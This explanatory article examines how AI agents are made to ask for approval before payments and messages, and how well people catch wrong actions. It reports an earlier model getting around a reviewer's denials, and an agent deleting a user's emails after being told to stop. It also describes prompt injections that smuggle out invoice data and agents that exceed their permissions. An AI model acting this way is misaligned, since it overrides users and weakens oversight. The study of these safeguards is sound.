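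| ChatGPT agent (2025, withdrawn) | Research and preparation | Purchases, emails | Account transfers, gambling |
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Reading and preparing on permitted sites | Bookings, payments, actions that are hard to reverse | Some restricted actions |
| ChatGPT apps, "Allow read actions" | Reading | Changes | Some sensitive actions |
| ChatGPT apps, "Allow low-risk actions" | Reading and minor changes | Some riskier actions | Other riskier actions |
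| Mistral Work | Steps that change nothing outside | Creating, modifying, sending, posting, deleting | Actions that the user declines |

Two recent developments make rules set in advance more important. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously, handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. They have their own confirmation policy because they often start work when the user isn't there. OpenAI and Visa also plan to let agents pay without the user checking out each time. Users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

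### Four ways to make an agent ask

Developers can require an agent to ask before paying by putting the rule in its instructions, training it to ask, using a second model to check its actions, or having the surrounding software block the payment until the user approves. Products often combine these methods, which fail in different ways.

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest way to tell an agent when to ask for confirmation, and the easiest to change. When testers found that dots sometimes handled sensitive disclosures and confirmations badly, OpenAI revised the confirmation policy. The revision fixed the problem in the scenarios the testers retried, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask. But because an instruction is only more text for the model to read, the model may misapply it, lose track of it during a long task or follow a planted instruction that contradicts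 it.

Training can make a model's habit of asking permission less dependent on the wording of any one prompt. OpenAI trained Operator's successor to ask before finalising purchases and emails. It later trained GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, to take care over consequential actions and to follow whatever confirmation policy it receives. A trained model can recognise a payment button on a site that its developers never saw. But it will still sometimes fail to ask, and users can't inspect what it has learned as they could a list of rules.

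A second model can review an agent's action before the agent takes it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit files in one folder and run commands but can't reach the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it ordinarily asks the user for approval. With Auto-review, a separate model approves or denies the request based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect. If it denies the request, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer method.

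In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way in four of the seven denied cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times rather than 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This measures convenience more than safety because, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand. To test safety, the researchers constructed cases the reviewer should deny. It denied 90.3 per cent of those in which the agent had been overeager, for instance by transferring data or carrying out an irreversible operation that the user didn't intend. It also denied 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's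 code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent, although they considered most of the missed cases minor.

Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. It does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request. Models also sometimes try to get around a denial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that began just after Auto-review had denied an action. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the denial in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. It mostly repeated a similar command, but in 0.3 per cent of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra did not try to get around the denial in any run.

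OpenAI has adapted Auto-review for dots, where the doubtful action is more likely to be a message or a purchase. To test it, the company edited records of real work by its employees' agents so that an action was no longer permitted, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. The reviewer did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. Everyday requests are often unclear in this way. For example, "Sort out my trip" might or might not be permission to buy a ticket.

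A block in the harness or the tool prevents the model from completing the action by itself. When the model proposes a call to a payment tool, the harness holds the call until the user approves it, so the payment doesn't happen even if the model doesn't request approval. Anthropic's Claude Code enforces rules of this kind for tools, commands, folders and web domains. A pause in the service's interface is not enough, because when a cancellation takes two calls, an agent can make both without consulting anyone unless something blocks the second.

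Blocks are harder to apply to an agent that uses a browser. A harness can easily detect a call named "send payment", but Operator's actions were clicks and keystrokes. A click in the same spot might open a menu on one page and buy a ticket on the next. The software has to interpret the page to predict what the click will do, which usually means relying on a model again. This is one reason to prefer connected apps for consequential actions, provided the user hasn't switched off the apps' confirmation prompts.

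Researchers have also built these checks into interfaces where the user takes part in the work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that shows the user an editable plan and starts only after they accept it. In the paper's example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the pick-up point in the plan, interrupts the agent to choose a different seat, and later enters the payment details and approves the booking. The user still needs to give this final approval because the price and the seat may not be known when the plan is made.

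Magentic-UI's lead agent uses a written description to decide when to ask the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues wanted as few interruptions as possible, so they told it to ask only for clarification or after other agents had failed. They arrived at this wording by trying the system informally. They had no record of the right moments to interrupt that they could use to tune it, and the same is true for most prompts of this kind.

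### Labelling unfamiliar tools

A harness has to identify risky calls before it can hold them for approval. The Model Context Protocol defines four hints about a tool's behavior that are meant to help with this. For example, a harness might let tools marked as read-only run freely and ask the user before running any tool marked as destructive.

However, the people who run the server write these labels, and the protocol cannot check them. A careless developer could mark a tool as read-only even though it also sends the results to a colleague, and an attacker could do so deliberately. A harness that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run the tool without asking the user.

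Another approach is to have a model classify each tool. Ting Yan tests this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, separately from the user study in the same paper. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the proxy discovers a tool, a language model uses the tool's name, description and list of inputs to label what the tool can do (such as spend, send or delete), how sensitive its data is and whether it affects outsiders. When the agent later calls the tool, the proxy applies the user's standing rule for those consequences, or the strictest rule if several apply.

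Three people labelled 120 tools, and Yan used 20 of them to refine the instructions. On the other 100, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0 per cent of tools, and its main action matched for 90.0 per cent. Agreement was 77.8 per cent on the sensitivity of the data and 86.9 per cent on whether the tool affected outsiders. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical collection might be easier to label. Simpler methods, such as looking for verbs in the tool's description, matched the human labels less often.

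The gap between 69 and 90 per cent matters in practice. Suppose a calendar tool creates an event and emails everyone invited. A model that labels it only as "create" has identified the main action, but a rule to ask before sending messages will not apply. The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless tool as dangerous, usually causes only an unnecessary prompt or block. Yan's proxy reduces the risk of missing an action by asking the user whenever the model reports low confidence or returns an invalid label, but this doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

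The human annotators read the same descriptions as the model and did not run the tools or inspect their code, so a tool with a false description could get the same wrong label from both. A harness should therefore ask by default about writes from an untrusted server, and relax the rule only after someone has checked what the tool does.

### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI usually measures confirmation recall, which is how often an agent asks before taking an action that requires confirmation. Operator scored 92 per cent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. A version built on OpenAI's o3 model later scored 94 per cent and asked before every financial transaction in the test. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0 per cent in July 2025, but OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. On critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked before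 100.0 per cent of financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages.

Recall doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent. It also doesn't measure whether the question described the action correctly or whether the user noticed a mistake. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. If Operator asked in 92 per cent of the relevant cases, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes it asked them about to achieve that reduction. If they caught 60 per cent, as assumed in the worked example above, confirmations would stop only about 55 per cent of all mistakes in those cases.

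For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead measured how often the model caused unintended outcomes, such as disclosing data, damaging something or making a transaction without authorisation. It gave the model tasks in realistic email, messaging, browsing, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy on when to pause for approval. The policy applies by default in ChatGPT.

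| Model | All unintended outcomes, no policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the older models. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell by about four fifths, while Astra's, which started much lower, fell by a little over a third. Even without the policy, Astra made slightly fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol did with it, which suggests that better training can achieve much of what a written instruction does. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it, a difference small enough to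 be chance.

These tests were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often Astra makes unauthorised payments in ordinary use. They do show that some failures remain even when an instruction is combined with training. A rate of 4.3 per cent is about one in 23, which would be unacceptable for large payments if there were no other safeguard. A block on the payment tool could stop the remaining cases if it recognised the payment and the user noticed what was wrong with it.

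OpenAI also tested whether emails could trick dots into unauthorised actions, such as forwarding private mail or diverting payments. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by a model that knew the confirmation policy. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI examined, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests and either notified the user or asked before continuing. Human testers found some weaknesses, but exploiting them typically took considerable preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

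### Acting without a valid yes

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and carried on after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only in the prompt, and nothing blocked the deletion tool. If the harness had held each deletion until she approved it, she wouldn't have lost messages when the agent failed to follow the instruction. She also needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on it following instructions, such as ending the program or withdrawing its access to the mailbox.

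Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or potentially severe. The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient, ordered the wrong item for food delivery, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, and set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date. Asking for confirmation would have given the user a chance to catch each mistake, but only if the request showed the relevant detail, such as the recipient's address. Rules based on the type of action might not catch the medication error, because many policies would class a new reminder as low-risk, although missing a dose could matter more than receiving the wrong meal.

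Users sometimes remove the permission check themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had let it run every command beginning with "python" without asking. Since a Python program can delete files or send data, this amounted to permission for nearly anything. The check still worked as designed, but the users had approved such a broad category of command that their approval was little evidence that they wanted any particular action. A narrower exception, for one program in one folder, would have avoided many of the same prompts at less risk.

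Permission can also outlast the task the user gave it for. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without an explicit announcement, so the agents had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and the confirmation policy. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6 per cent of runs contained a moderate breach, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. With ten, 19.7 per cent did. No run contained a severe breach. In a separate test, dots passed all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task. The difference between the two tests suggests that a harness should attach each approval to a particular task and let it expire when the task ends, so that the agent doesn't have to infer whether it still applies.

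## Do people catch the wrong action when they are asked?

In experiments, people refused between a third and three quarters of the bad actions they were asked to confirm, depending on what the prompt showed and what they had decided beforehand. OpenAI's estimate that confirmations removed about 90 per cent of the risk from Operator's mistakes implied a much higher rate, with users catching nearly every mistake the agent asked them about.

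### Approving actions one at a time

In the user study for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

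One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. In a second group of 44, a model let eight harmless actions through and the participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information). All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

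The table gives the share of prompts about each overreaching action that people approved.

| Overreaching action | Asked about everything | Prompts filtered by a model | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
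| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

In the first group, 30 of the 96 approvals were for the phone call, which few travellers would mind. Excluding the phone call, the group's approval rate falls to 32 per cent. The worked example above assumed that people catch 60 per cent of errors, which may therefore be slightly too low for more serious actions.

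Approving an action wasn't necessarily a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it, and some people may have wanted the insurance. It is harder to explain why about a third let the assistant delete a work record or read their private messages. But no real money or data was at stake, so participants had less reason to be careful. Those who decided on every action took about eight seconds over each.

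The second group answered ten prompts instead of 18 but did not refuse more overreach. The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to test for approval fatigue. Still, the result does not support the idea that people become more careful as soon as an agent asks them less often.

### Why people's own rules protected them less

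The group that set standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), even though rules let people decide calmly before the agent offers something tempting, such as a lounge pass. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited more than half of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but found a similar result among the participants recruited earlier.

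Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. They faced 245 overreaching actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

If they had approved these prompts at the first group's rate of 40.3 per cent, about 80 actions would have gone through instead of 133. They would have blocked 61 per cent of overreach overall, about the same as the first group. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from how people answered the prompts.

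Yan can't say why they approved so readily, because the study did not collect the participants' reasons. The people most likely to refuse an action may already have set a "never" rule, leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. This can explain only part of the difference, since the approval rate is still 58 per cent even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refused prompt. Setting rules may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess.

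People had reason to choose "ask" for spending, since a "never" rule would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass. Before setting rules, participants had judged two examples of each kind of action. When someone's two answers differed, they chose "ask" in 53 of 66 cases. But many also chose "ask" for reading private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, because every attempt that day was overreach. Of 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". That was reasonable, because they didn't know what the assistant would propose.

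Having that option often led people to approve things they had earlier rejected. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule produced a prompt about an overreaching action after the participant had said "never" to a matching example. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a person who is sure about a kind of action is safer with a rule that allows or blocks it without asking.

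Yan suggests that agents propose narrower rules based on what the user has already approved. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to their partner, the agent could offer to allow those automatically but still ask about new recipients. The settings page could also estimate how many prompts an "ask" rule will produce. Designers shouldn't judge such changes by how secure people feel, because participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control.

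### How much the prompt's content matters

Some bad actions look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so a reader can see the problem only by knowing both what the user asked for and where the file's contents came from.

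The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first interface gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones in a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor.

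| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

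Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in the full log, which reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description. The combined statement reduced them by another 8.3 points, but this was a difference of only ten decisions, 29 unsafe approvals against 39. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate the benefit at 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the statement or the log.

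People with the combined statement took about twice as long as those with the short description. They also refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests, compared with 8 per cent. These drawbacks matter more outside the laboratory, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are malicious. If ten requests in 1,000 were malicious and people approved and refused at the same rates as in the experiment, the combined statement would stop about three more malicious requests than the short description. People would also refuse 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for large payments, but hardly for calendar entries.

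In practice, people who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer good ones and miss more bad ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the proportion of bad requests, which would show how large these effects are.

The statements in the experiment were also always correct. A working product needs software to trace where each file came from and write the statement. When the researchers tested their own version of this software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations. Nobody yet knows how many of the remaining 13 a person would catch, and a reassuring summary might make them easier to miss.

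### Supervising an agent on a shopping page

In Yan's experiment and the ledger study, participants judged requests that the researchers had written. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied a situation closer to booking travel online. Participants completed tasks on web pages with manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, such as a box already ticked in the seller's favour. Some worked alone, while others supervised an agent and could take over at any time.

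Supervising an agent often helped people avoid traps. With pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, 80 per cent of supervisors avoided the trap, compared with 33 per cent of people working alone. With hidden information, the figures were 33 and 20 per cent. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows supervisors doing better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. Supervisors often did better because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they hadn't identified the trap.

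Supervisors almost always examined the agent's work when it asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. Between those moments they mostly accepted what it did. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One noticed afterwards that the agent might have picked a smaller pack of bin bags than she wanted. She would not have learned about the larger packs from a confirmation request that accurately described the chosen one.

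Tang and colleagues therefore argue that a yes-or-no question is not enough, and that the agent should also tell the user which fees, terms and alternatives it checked. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices before asking for confirmation, and another wanted it to highlight the important terms instead of showing a long account of its thinking. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. If an agent picks a flight because it is the cheapest, a traveller who cares more about arriving on time can object only if they know the reason for the choice.

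### Attention over weeks and months

Computer security researchers studied inattentive approval long before AI agents existed, and Hossain and colleagues summarise some of this work. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. A large 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt was more encouraging, because it showed that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

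The best long-term evidence about agents comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. It divided each person's reviews into ten consecutive stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first stage to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

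In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human code in the same projects, but by June they approved it about ten percentage points more often, so they had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' submissions had hardly changed in size, so they probably hadn't become easier to review. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the data better than a justified increase in trust, because people who approved more also commented less.

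This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because better code would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments, and all the main agents received updates during the period. The study didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed, so its data can't distinguish fatigue from well-founded trust. The time between submission and review more than tripled, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that probably reflects reviewers' backlogs more than how carefully they read.

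In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted known defects, but first they interviewed 12 regular users of AI. The users said they checked its work when the stakes were high and cut corners when they were in a hurry or the system had repeatedly done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose to check less, while others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong.

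In the main experiment, 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. The programmers had been warned that these checks were incomplete, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

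The time programmers spent on a task was a better sign of careful work than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no benefit when they compared all the tasks before and after an obvious failure. But if the effect is real, people may review an agent's next request carefully after it makes a mistake, then become careless soon afterwards.

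Some people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. In 80 reports, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a user might approve a routine request to install a program without knowing that the installation script also runs hidden code. People tend to publish reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often approval fails.

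Turan's simulation, described above, probably understates the problem in one respect, because its reviewer catches every dangerous action until fatigue sets in, while fresh participants in these experiments missed many. None of these studies measured how a real reviewer's error rate rises with the number of prompts.

People may also approve an action because they disagree that it is risky. Turan's three artificial reviewers had an overall agreement score of 0.52. The score was 0.71 between the cautious reviewer and the one focused on compliance, but only 0.42 between the cautious and pragmatic ones. Since all three saw the same actions, this probably reflects how much risk each would tolerate. A better prompt can correct a misunderstanding about what an action does, but it won't settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

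### From code review to bookings and messages

A booking is easier to check than a program in some ways. The important facts fit on a phone screen, and the traveller knows which city they want to visit. They can notice in a second that "Birmingham, Alabama" is wrong, while finding a defect in a billing program may take ten minutes. Travellers also have their own holidays and money at stake, which the volunteers in these experiments did not.

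But programmers, unlike travellers, have training, automatic tests and often a chance to fix the code before anyone uses it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent. A traveller facing unfamiliar fare rules may be more like the beginners. Some errors also can't be seen in the booking itself, such as the agent's failure to mention a cheaper flexible fare.

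Habituation depends on how often people face similar prompts. Someone who books three flights a year is unlikely to tire of flight confirmations, but may carry over the habit of clicking "yes" from dozens of prompts about emails and calendar entries. An employee who approves an agent's outgoing messages all day is in a similar position to the code reviewers, so approval of routine messages will probably become less careful over time. The programming studies don't provide a reliable error rate for bookings. Yan's figure of 40.3 per cent is a better starting point because it comes from travel, purchases and messages.

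The finding about confidence probably does apply here. A confirmation page with the right logo and destination looks like success to a user, as passing tests did to the programmers. Unless something on the page points to the problem, a user can feel sure about a booking after checking only the parts that are correct.

### What a good prompt shows

A useful confirmation prompt shows the user's request next to the action the agent is about to take. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the original instruction exactly, so that people don't have to rely on memory. They also recommend taking the details of the action from the system's records instead of the agent's description. Ensuring that the approved action is the one that runs is a separate problem.

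The prompt should state the result in ordinary language, including any cost or loss that the user might not expect. Zhong and colleagues found that commands often don't make their effects clear. The same is true of a button marked "Complete booking". The prompt should also list any difference from the user's request on a separate line. Otherwise the user has to check every date, price and name against the request, and will probably stop after the first few that match.

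Suppose a traveller asks for a return flight to Lisbon and the agent finds nothing that meets every condition. The two prompts below concern the same non-refundable ticket.

| Part of the prompt | Poor prompt | Good prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Not shown | "Lisbon, out 12 May, back 15 May, under £250, changeable if possible" |
| Exact action | "Complete your Lisbon booking" | Buy one return ticket for Ana Reis: out 12 May at 09:10, back 16 May at 18:40 |
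| Recipient of the money | Not shown | The airline, from the card ending 4417 |
| Amount | "From £219" | £243 in total, including £24 for a bag |
| Cancellation terms | "Fare conditions apply" | No refund and no changes after purchase |
| What changed | Not shown | You return a day later than you asked, and you can't change the ticket |
| What the agent checked | "Best option found" | Three airlines. The cheapest return on 15 May costs £291. Hotel for the extra night not checked |
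| Choices | A large "Continue" and a small "Cancel" | "Buy for £243", "See the 15 May flight" and "Don't buy", in the same size |

The good prompt gives Ana a reason to stop. The ticket is £48 cheaper than the one for the day she wanted, but a night in a hotel might cost more than she saves. The line about the hotel also follows Hossain and colleagues' advice to show missing evidence as missing. Without it, Ana might think the agent had considered the whole trip.

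In the second example, an email, the user has asked an agent to tell dinner guests that the time has changed, and the agent has selected a mailing list with a similar name and attached a spreadsheet.

| Part of the prompt | Poor prompt | Good prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Not shown | "Tell everyone coming on Thursday that dinner is now at 8" |
| Exact action | "Send dinner update" | Send the message below with the attachment "guests.xlsx" |
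| Recipients | "Dinner list" | 46 people: the 12 guests and 34 others, nine of them outside the company. Tap to see all names |
| Amount | Not shown | One email to 46 addresses, no charge |
| Cancellation terms | Not shown | You can't take it back once someone has read it |
| What changed | Not shown | You asked to tell the guests. This also sends their phone numbers to 34 people who aren't coming |
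| Content | A summary: "Lets everyone know about the new time" | The full text and a preview of the spreadsheet |
| Choices | "Send" and "Cancel" | "Send to the 12 guests without the file", "Edit", "Send to all 46" and "Don't send" |

Like the statement about the invoice rows, the line about phone numbers combines facts that might look harmless alone, in this case about the recipients and the attachment. It describes the effect and leaves the judgement to the user, who may have a reason to contact the whole list.

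If the software can detect that the agent has gone beyond the request, it should usually have the agent correct the action before involving the user. For example, the agent can remove 34 unintended invitees without asking. Ana does need to be asked about her flight, because no ticket meets all her conditions and only she can decide which condition to give up. Prompts are most useful for choices like hers and when the software lacks the evidence to decide.

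These examples combine ideas from several studies, none of which tested this exact layout. They are also long. People in the ledger study found the two most detailed interfaces considerably more demanding than the short description, so prompts this detailed suit only serious actions. On a phone, the differences from the request, the total price and the cancellation terms should come first, with the rest one tap away.

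The wording of a prompt can also influence the answer. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval, whereas a phrase like "Best option found" makes refusal seem unreasonable. For a very large payment, the software could ask the user to enter the expected amount or destination before showing the agent's proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this kind of commitment because people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own.

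### Does approval merely shift the blame?

A sceptic might say that confirmation prompts mainly protect the company that makes the agent, which can point to the user's click if a booking turns out to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of human oversight falls almost entirely on users, who rarely get what they need to do it well, though they don't reject oversight itself. They add that supervising automated systems for long periods wears down the attention and skills it requires. Tang and colleagues warn that without agreed rules, responsibility ends up with the people least able to manage the risk.

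In Yan's study, people who decided on every action stopped about 60 per cent of the overreach, all of which would have gone ahead without a check. They still let 94 per cent of the required actions through. In the ledger study, people refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests even when they saw only the short description, and 76 per cent when they saw the combined statement. Asking for approval is therefore worthwhile, but not enough on its own.

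In everyday use, people probably catch a smaller share of wrong actions than the participants did. The participants knew their job was to judge requests, and they saw a bad one every two or three prompts. A user who has approved 200 correct actions in a row may well do worse. The objection is therefore strongest for frequent, vague prompts that people have learned to dismiss, and weak for an occasional, specific question about £243, especially if the user can see what is wrong and has time to refuse.

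Companies also have a reason to check whether approvals are meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train an agent to treat each approval as a success, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. They predict this risk but report no experiment demonstrating it. Approval rates alone would not reveal the problem, because a rising rate could mean either a better agent or a less attentive user.

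One way to tell the difference, suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known errors among the prompts and count how many of the errors people catch. A travel agency could do this with employees who approve bookings all day, as long as its software cancels the planted requests before they reach an airline. If the employees begin to miss more errors, the agency could give them a break, reduce the number of prompts or move some of the work to a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use such data to judge workers' performance. Testing ordinary travellers with fake bookings would be harder to justify, so a company would need to study volunteers before release or ask users afterwards whether they got what they wanted.

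## How does an idempotency key prevent a second booking or charge?

Ana, the traveller in the example above, decides to fly home on 16 May and needs a hotel in Lisbon for the extra night. She approves a non-refundable room for £95, and her agent sends the booking request. Half a minute later the connection times out. She may now end up with two rooms or none, depending on what the agent does next, even if she read the prompt carefully.

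As with the flight payment described earlier, the agent cannot tell whether the request got lost, only the reply got lost, or the hotel's system is still working on it. A timeout or error that doesn't show which of these happened is an ambiguous outcome. Trying again might secure the room or cost Ana another £95. An error is not ambiguous if the system rejects the request before trying to book anything, for example because the arrival date is missing. The agent can then safely add the date and resend the request.

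The agent could do a read-back, which means looking for the booking in the hotel's records. Malcolm Featonby, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, which the annotation site Hypothesis (2021) reproduces at length, that such checks take considerable work to build for a rare problem. He adds that a matching record doesn't show who created it. Ana's partner, for example, might have booked a room at the same hotel. The agent might also check too early, while the original request is still in progress.

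### Operations that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect on the system's state as performing it once. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, because a second call leaves it cancelled. Creating a booking or sending an email isn't, because each call adds another booking or puts another copy in the recipient's inbox.

Small differences in a tool's design can determine whether an agent can safely repeat an operation. "Cancel booking 4471" is safe to repeat, but "cancel my latest booking" is not, because the second call cancels the next most recent booking. "Set the deposit to £50" is also safe to repeat, while "add £50 to the deposit" takes another £50 each time.

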